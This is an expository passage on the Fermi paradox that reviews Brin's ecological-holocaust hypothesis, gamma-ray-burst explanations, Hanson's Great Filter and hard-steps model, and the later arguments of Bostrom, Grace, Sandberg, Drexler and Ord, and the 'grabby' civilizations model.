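Some of these will be nursery worlds, planets with a stable biosphere on which intelligence can slowly evolve. Brin estimates from the Earth's history that a nursery world needs about three billion years before its animals are complex enough to evolve intelligence. After that it could produce intelligent species fairly often. Small mammals survived the extinction 65 million years ago and their descendants include us, so if humans vanished, mice might evolve into another intelligent species in a similar time. Settlers would interrupt this cycle by displacing or killing the native animals. The longer they stayed, the longer the planet would take to recover.

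If population pressure drives the expansion, the oldest colonies suffer most, because their neighbours are just as crowded. Brin thought interstellar war too expensive, so he expected people to fight within each system, over asteroids, sunlight and the gases that space habitats must replenish. The people in orbit could win by dropping asteroids on the planet's cities.

Brin's comparison is Easter Island. Jones had taken the growth and emigration rates for his model of settlement from Polynesian history, and Brin pointed out that the same history includes what happened after settlement. In his account, the islanders destroyed their forest within a few generations, could no longer build boats to fish or leave, and had nearly wiped themselves out by the time Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have since disputed that collapse.

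If colonies last only a limited time, the settled region becomes hollow. The living part is a shell whose thickness w equals the speed of the frontier multiplied by the lifetime of a colony. For illustration, take a frontier that moves at 0.01 of the speed of light and colonies that last 10,000 years, which gives a shell 100 light-years thick. In a sphere of radius R, the living fraction is

1 − (1 − w/R)³

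or about 49 percent when R is 500 light-years. The Galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so a larger region can grow only sideways, and the exponent falls from 3 to 2. At a radius of 10,000 light-years, just 2 percent of the region is alive. On Jones's slower frontier, at 0.0016 of the speed of light, the shell would be only 16 light-years thick. The lecture summary compares the last stage to a ring of burning grass that eventually goes out.

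With these figures, each star spends 10,000 years inside the shell. If a wave of settlement passed every 60 million years, the star would be inhabited for 1/6,000 of the time, and a species that evolved between waves would see empty systems around it. Because the waves recur, the Galaxy as a whole could stay near equilibrium. Brin accepts that some settlers would protect the worlds they adopted, but they would not prevent the damage, because they could not make distant colonies do the same and greedier settlers would probably spread faster.

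The population-pressure explanation is weakest in the interior, where the older colonies are. Hanson argues in *The Great Filter* that when disaster befalls an old colony, others should soon return to try again. If settlers had occupied 10¹¹ systems and 1 percent of the colonies survived, a billion inhabited systems would remain. Population pressure may be a single cause, but it has to ruin nearly every settled system separately, which is close to the uniformity Brin objects to in other explanations.

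The ruined colonies should also have left remains. Ćirković asks where the earlier settlers went and why we do not see their very old engineering works. If they died out, their extinction needs its own explanation. He adds that the hypothesis works only if the rates of expansion and natural recovery fall within a particular range. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) states that if one civilization had colonized the entire Galaxy, it must have collapsed without leaving any evidence that we have detected.

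This may be less demanding than it sounds. Ian Crawford of Birkbeck College, in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), cites work suggesting that huge structures around stars may not last long without maintenance. As they grind down, starlight would push the smallest fragments into interstellar space. Crawford proposes searching lunar soil for specks of unusual alloys about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which would also test Brin's hypothesis.

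Brin wondered whether a wave of alien settlers had reached the Earth. In his view, the dinosaurs were already declining before the impact 65 million years ago, much as African wildlife declines around people today. The settlers might have begun the extinctions, and their enemies might have finished them by aiming an asteroid at the colony, since a deliberate impact would look like a natural one. The time since then roughly matches the 60 million years that Jones's settlers need to fill the Galaxy. Brin suggested searching the asteroids for abandoned cities, but he ranked this explanation "perhaps near the bottom" of his catalogue. A natural impact explains the same evidence without aliens.

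The rest of the fossil record is a bigger problem. Waves 60 million years apart would have passed the Earth more than thirty times during the two billion years when it had only simple single-celled life. By Brin's own argument, even careless visitors would have changed everything that evolved afterwards. Either the waves nearly always missed the Earth, or they began recently, in which case the Galaxy is not near equilibrium.

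Brin suggests that the Earth may be the first nursery world to have recovered since the last wave. The lecture summary objects that this makes the Earth special and so breaks Brin's own rule. The objection is strong if "first" means first in the Galaxy. Within one region, however, some planet has to recover before the others, and its inhabitants would find no neighbours. On a planet that recovered later, a species would probably find settlers already there, or never evolve at all.

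### A single cause from astrophysics

The gamma-ray bursts that Ćirković favours as an explanation would act on many worlds at once without any aliens being responsible. Annis starts from the observed rate of about 300 bursts a year across roughly a billion galaxies, which averages one burst per galaxy every three million years. He assumes that the rate has fallen exponentially as the universe has aged:

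r(t) = r(0) × e^(−t/τ)

With τ set at 2.5 billion years, the present interval between bursts in our Galaxy is about 220 million years. Annis estimates that land animals need about 200 million years to produce intelligence: 100 million for sufficiently complex classes such as mammals to appear, and another 100 million for one of them to become intelligent. For most of the Galaxy's history the bursts came too often for that, but the interval is now long enough for intelligence to appear.

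Annis compares this to a phase transition, such as water freezing when the temperature drops. The Galaxy is passing from an equilibrium empty of intelligence to one full of it, and the change should take about 100 million years. The proposal easily passes the test of non-exclusiveness, since one physical process acts on every planet regardless of how anyone behaves. It gives up Brin's assumption that the Galaxy is near equilibrium today, but offers a reason why we live during the change.

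The match between the two times depends heavily on τ, for which Annis chose a plausible value. If τ were five billion years, the same reasoning would put the present interval at about 20 million years, too short for intelligence to evolve. Annis also assumes that a burst would kill most land life throughout the Galaxy. The atmosphere blocks gamma rays, so a burst would most likely kill by damaging the ozone layer. By the estimate he cites, halving the ozone would multiply the most harmful ultraviolet light fiftyfold.

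Ćirković prefers this kind of explanation to deadly probes because scientists know more about how it might work. It also gives radio astronomers a reason to keep listening, since more and more civilizations should be reaching our stage. He admits that either mechanism could miss some old inhabited worlds, and that nobody has yet found a clearly non-exclusive solution that meets every other requirement.

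### Which explanation Brin preferred

Crawford reads Brin differently. He thinks the answer to the Fermi paradox is probably either the zoo hypothesis or the rarity of technological species, and writes that the zoo hypothesis "appears to have been" Brin's preferred explanation, in a form that might better be called the nursery hypothesis.

The evidence for this is the end of the 1983 paper, as Science Frontiers reprinted it. Brin imagines that an old and noble culture might have taught later spacefarers to respect the hidden potential of life. The Great Silence might then be like the quiet of a child's nursery, where adults speak softly to avoid disturbing the infant's dreams. In *Xenology* he says he hopes such races appear from time to time.

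But two paragraphs earlier Brin concludes that only deadly probes and ecological holocaust appear "wholly consistent with observation and with non-exclusivity", and he calls both depressing to consider. His objections to the zoo hypothesis in *Xenology* fit this conclusion, and he says he has no favourite in the paper. Crawford is probably right about what Brin hoped for, but Brin never says that the evidence supports it.

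The nursery has one advantage over an ordinary zoo. If every later species learned restraint from the same ancient teacher, their agreement would have a single cause, as non-exclusiveness requires. But by Brin's own account of settlement, that agreement would be fragile, because settlers who ignored the lesson would spread faster than those who kept to it.

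## What the Great Filter argument took from Brin

Brin used the silence to ask about other civilizations, and Robin Hanson later used it to assess humanity's prospects. In *The Great Filter*, written in 1996 and last revised in 1998, Hanson argues that something makes it extremely unlikely that dead matter will ever lead to a civilization spreading visibly through space. He named this obstacle the Great Filter and asked how much of it humanity still has to get through.

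### From an empty sky to a filter

Hanson starts from the tendency of life to expand. Like Brin, he thinks a few settlers are enough for life to spread, because their descendants can soon outnumber everyone who stayed behind. Competing societies also tend to expand. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, Europeans explored instead. Hanson therefore expects some of our descendants to settle other stars if they can.

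He adds that a million years of population growth at historical rates, which he puts at more than 0.001 percent a year, would exceed the limits on computing in the observable universe. Growth at exactly 0.001 percent would not, since it multiplies a population only about 22,000 times in a million years. But at the 0.1 percent that Jones assumed in his model of settlement, the population grows by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰⁰, so the claim holds for any rate close to that.

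He also expects expansion to be visible. Settlers who turned asteroids into solar collectors would change the light of their star, and more advanced ones might take whole stars apart. Yet astronomers can explain the planets, stars and galaxies they see by lifeless processes. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, doubts that expansion would be so visible. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light carries about as much energy as nine hours of sunlight on a square kilometre near the Earth, so a civilization could send out a great many without building anything we would notice. Ivliev still concludes from our failure to find any probes that no old civilization with this ability arose within reach of us. The lack of discovered probes is weaker evidence than the natural appearance of the stars, and Hanson allows that small colonies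 in the asteroid belt would be hard to detect.

If expansion is both likely and visible, the silence means that nobody has begun to expand anywhere we could see. Hanson sets out the path to expansion in nine stages:

1. a suitable star system
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
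8. humanity's present stage
9. expansion through space

At least one of these transitions must be very improbable. Biologists have plausible accounts of how each past transition could have happened fairly easily, and technological optimists have a plausible account of the last one. Hanson argues that these accounts cannot all be right.

The observable universe has about 10²² stars, and no civilization from any of them has visibly expanded. If evolution is so difficult that only a hundred stars have ever produced a civilization like ours, we might still have something like a one percent chance of expanding. If evolution is easy and 10¹² stars have produced such civilizations, our chance is probably no better than one in 10¹², unless we differ from the others in some way that matters. Easy past steps are therefore bad news for our future. Finding extraterrestrials would be bad news for the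 same reason, and worse the nearer they were, because close neighbours would suggest that many civilizations reach our stage. Hanson therefore thought it would be better to hear nothing than to detect a signal, although radio astronomers usually justify their searches by what a signal might teach us.

### Eleven steps and five locks

Hanson then asked what could produce such a large filter. Eleven steps that each let through one case in a hundred would be enough, since 100¹¹ is 10²². He counts these steps differently from the nine stages above: one is having the right sort of planet around the right sort of star, about nine are hard steps in evolution, and one is avoiding self-destruction once a civilization has reached our level.

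A hard step is a trial-and-error stage of evolution whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. Hanson estimated that each one took about 0.3 billion years on Earth. If the expected wait was 30 billion years, the chance of success within 0.3 billion is about one percent. (The calculation is rough. The steps only have to fit into the total time, in any proportions, and allowing for this makes success a few thousand times likelier. To filter out as much as Hanson wanted, the nine steps would need expected waits of about 70 billion years.)

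It may seem odd that steps of very different difficulty should all take about 0.3 billion years. Hanson was building on a model that Brandon Carter published in 1983, and he explained the result with an example. You have one hour to open five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, so each lock usually takes ten times as long as the one before. You will open all five within the hour only about once in 10,000 attempts. Hanson worked out the average times for those rare successes:

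| Lock | Usual time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The last two locks take the same time, although one is ten times harder, because a lock that usually takes 100 hours is almost as likely to open in one minute of the hour as in any other. Making a lock harder lowers the chance that you open it within the hour, but has almost no effect on when it opens if you succeed.

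The hard steps in Earth's history should be roughly evenly spaced, because only planets where every step succeeded have anyone to study their fossils. Hanson found about five major changes, 0.5 to 2 billion years apart. He then adjusted the list because some changes had to wait for the environment to change. Complex cells, for example, need oxygen, which could not build up until the iron in the oceans had rusted. He finally estimated seven to nine hard steps, including the origin of life, sex, the amniote egg that let animals breed on land, and perhaps a capacity for language in mammals.

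The model also predicts that the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable should be about as long as one hard step. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) later estimated that complex life has 1.1 billion years left, over three times what Hanson had predicted. In the model, e hard steps in a habitable period of 5.4 billion years take an average of 5.4/(e + 1) billion years each, so 1.1 billion years implies about four steps. But life appeared only about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, which implies about twelve. The fossil record is therefore compatible with the model but does little to narrow down the number of steps.

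### Hanson's debt to Brin

Hanson cites Brin's 1983 paper twice, once for the name "The Great Silence" and once for its idea of predatory probes, which he objects would probably colonize the systems they visited. His reference list also includes an anthology that Brin edited with Thomas Kuiper, but the text never refers to it. He cites Hart and Tipler for the importance of the absence of aliens, and Carter for hard steps. He does not mention Brin's contact equation or his test of non-exclusiveness.

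Brin and Hanson also had different aims. Brin wanted to know which factor keeps contact rare, so he could treat a tiny chance of life beginning and a short lifetime for civilizations as rival explanations. Hanson was concerned with what these explanations imply for our future, and there they have opposite implications, because we have already passed the origin of life but our civilization could still end. Brin's equation also has a term for visibility, so it allows for a Galaxy full of flourishing civilizations that we fail to notice. Hanson largely rules this out by assuming that expansion is easy to see.

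Brin's deadly probes would also violate an assumption in Hanson's arithmetic. Hanson infers odds of one in 10²² per star from the silence by treating each small region of space as an independent trial. If one civilization's probes destroy all other civilizations, the trials are not independent, and life could pass every step easily on most planets without producing a second expansion. We could then infer little from the silence about how difficult evolution is, though our own prospects would still be poor.

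Hanson's argument most closely resembles Brin's in its treatment of explanations based on behaviour. Sagan and Newman had argued that civilizations must outgrow aggression or destroy themselves, and others had predicted that advanced societies would prefer spiritual goals to material growth. Hanson replied that such outcomes would have to follow from situations like ours "with a very high reliability", and that nobody had given a reason to expect this. Even if only one civilization in a million survived our stage, that would account for only a factor of 10⁶ out of 10²². Brin's non-exclusiveness similarly requires a reason why all civilizations would behave alike.

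This doesn't show that Hanson got the idea from Brin. Hart had made a similar demand in 1975, and Hanson cites a 1978 paper by Sebastian von Hoerner when he says he expects civilizations to be diverse. Hanson also expects less diversity than Brin does. He thinks cultures and bodies would vary widely, but that competition would eliminate choices that leave a civilization with fewer descendants. If so, most long-lived civilizations might well end up expanding.

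### Brin on the filter

Brin later adopted Hanson's term but used it more loosely. In his 2014 essay for Cato Unbound, the Great Filter is whatever keeps the number of observable civilizations low. That would include anything that makes thriving civilizations hard to see, which Hanson's filter leaves out.

Brin also questioned the motives of people who place the filter in the past. Supporters of uniqueness, he wrote, have "a desire to believe that whatever is suppressing the numbers must lie behind us", since humanity could then look forward to an empty Galaxy and a safe future. Hanson does think most of the filter probably lies in biological evolution. But he also worried about wishful thinking, which he saw in theories of peaceful, unexpansive aliens, and he wanted people to take possible disasters more seriously in case he was wrong. The comforting conclusion may still be true, and even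 the version of uniqueness Brin finds most plausible, in which intelligence rarely evolves, would put much of the filter behind us.

Feudalism, one of Brin's own candidates, may still be ahead. He thinks societies that keep power dispersed are unstable, because some people in every generation try to restore the old hierarchy. Humanity's escape from feudalism could therefore be temporary.

### Why Bostrom hoped Mars was dead

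The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Where Are They?* (2008), applied the argument to the search for life on Mars. If life began independently on two planets around one star, its origin is probably easy, and the filter must come later. Fossils of microbes would be bad news, and fossils of a vertebrate would be much worse, because they would rule out most of evolution as the place where the filter lies. Bostrom therefore hoped that Mars would prove sterile. The argument depends on independent origins because, as Hanson had already pointed out, we would learn little from finding life on both planets if rocks had carried it from one to the other.

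Bostrom looked for past filters among steps that happened only once and took a long time. Complex cells fit, since they took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler ones and, as far as anyone knows, did so only once. But as Hanson's locks illustrate, a long delay can distinguish a hard step from an easy one without showing whether the step was hard enough to be most of the filter.

Bostrom argued that a filter in the future would have to destroy virtually every advanced civilization. This rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. It also rules out collapses that a society can recover from, since even a thousand of them would cause little delay on a cosmic timescale. He thought the most likely candidate was a technology that nearly every civilization discovers and almost none survives. Bostrom credited Hanson with the Great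 Filter and used the phrase "the great silence" in lower case, without mentioning Brin.

Bostrom's list of dangers included a superintelligent AI with destructive goals. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, argues that such an AI would itself expand through space, so the silence is as much evidence against the existence of such AIs as against the existence of their makers. The argument is weaker if the AI expands at nearly the speed of light, because we would have little warning before it arrived.

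### Grace's argument for a filter ahead

In 2010 Katja Grace, then finishing an undergraduate thesis at the Australian National University, argued that our own existence is evidence of a filter ahead of us. She used the self-indication assumption, under which a possible world is more likely in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you.

Suppose two possible worlds each have a billion habitable planets, only one of which ever produces an expanding civilization. In the first world the filter comes early, so just one planet reaches our stage. In the second, all billion planets reach our stage and all but one then fail. Both worlds look equally silent, but the second has a billion times as many civilizations in our position. If the two worlds seemed equally likely to begin with, the assumption therefore makes the second a billion times likelier.

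Hanson (2010) accepted the argument in *Beware future filters*. He wrote that he had "drastically" increased his estimate of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and was much keener on improving refuges. He reported that Grace's thesis had found the same tendency in all three main methods for this kind of reasoning.

The self-indication assumption is controversial, partly because it can favour a crowded universe so strongly that ordinary evidence hardly matters. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* objects instead that, if advanced civilizations can simulate people like us, the assumption also favours worlds with huge numbers of simulations, which require civilizations that survived long enough to run them.

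### Uncertainty about the origin of life

Hanson, Bostrom and Grace all tried to locate the filter. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that there was never a strong reason to expect alien civilizations. People who use the Drake equation usually multiply single best guesses as if each were certain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance of a civilization at any star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use the middle value, 0.1, for all nine, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, 21 percent of galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilizations per galaxy, but a minority of crowded galaxies accounts for much of it.

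The real uncertainties are much wider. The rate at which life begins depends on chemistry that nobody understands well, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the uncertainty in that rate at 200 orders of magnitude or more. Their estimates for all the factors give an average of 27 million civilizations in the Galaxy but a median of 0.32. Before taking the silence into account, they give a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

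How much the silence should change these figures depends on what evidence it includes. A failure to find signals from a thousand nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy only to 53 percent. If a civilization would have settled our region permanently, the absence of settlers raises that chance to 99.6 percent. This supports Brin's decision to treat the silence as much more than a lack of radio signals.

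The update also suggests that the filter is behind us. Depending on the evidence used, it lowers the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, but lowers the median estimate for the lifetime of civilizations by at most a factor of two. The silence is therefore only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

That result depends largely on which factors were treated as uncertain to begin with. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord let the chance that an intelligent species becomes detectable vary only between 0.01 and 1, so it could not account for much of the filter. They acknowledge that the conclusion could change if this factor were also radically uncertain, or if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Anyone who starts, as Grace does, from the self-indication assumption would also disagree, because that assumption counts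 heavily against worlds in which life hardly ever begins.

### Expanding civilizations beyond our view

In the 2021 model, Hanson and colleagues suggest that expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby", exist but are too far away for us to see yet. Each one spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and prevents anyone like us from arising there.

Hanson and colleagues' main evidence is that humanity seems to have appeared early. If life must pass n hard steps, its chance of passing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some small stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most advanced life should appear around them in the distant future. Grabby civilizations would explain why we are here now, because they will soon fill the universe and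 leave nowhere for later species to evolve. Our early appearance is much less puzzling if planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection depends on advanced life having to follow a path much like Earth's.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. They estimate how often grabby civilizations appear by assuming that our own date is typical of the dates when they do, and they infer how fast these civilizations expand from the fact that we see none. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilization that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light would be visible to us for nine billion years before it arrived. At 80 percent of the speed of light, it would be visible for only 250 million years. Fast expansion therefore makes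 an empty sky unsurprising, because grabby civilizations would already have arrived at most of the places from which they could be seen.

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. The model assumes that these civilizations all expand at the same speed, which fits Hanson's view of competition better than Brin's expectation of diversity. It also rules out the zoo hypothesis by assumption.

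The conclusion about quieter neighbours is much the same as in 1996. Suppose grabby civilizations develop from ordinary ones like ours. If the Galaxy has ever had even one other ordinary civilization, we should expect fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary civilizations to become grabby. If another is active in the Galaxy now, we should expect fewer than one in ten million to do so, even with an average lifetime of a million years for ordinary civilizations. A radio signal from a nearby star would therefore suggest that humanity's chance of spreading beyond the Galaxy is very small.
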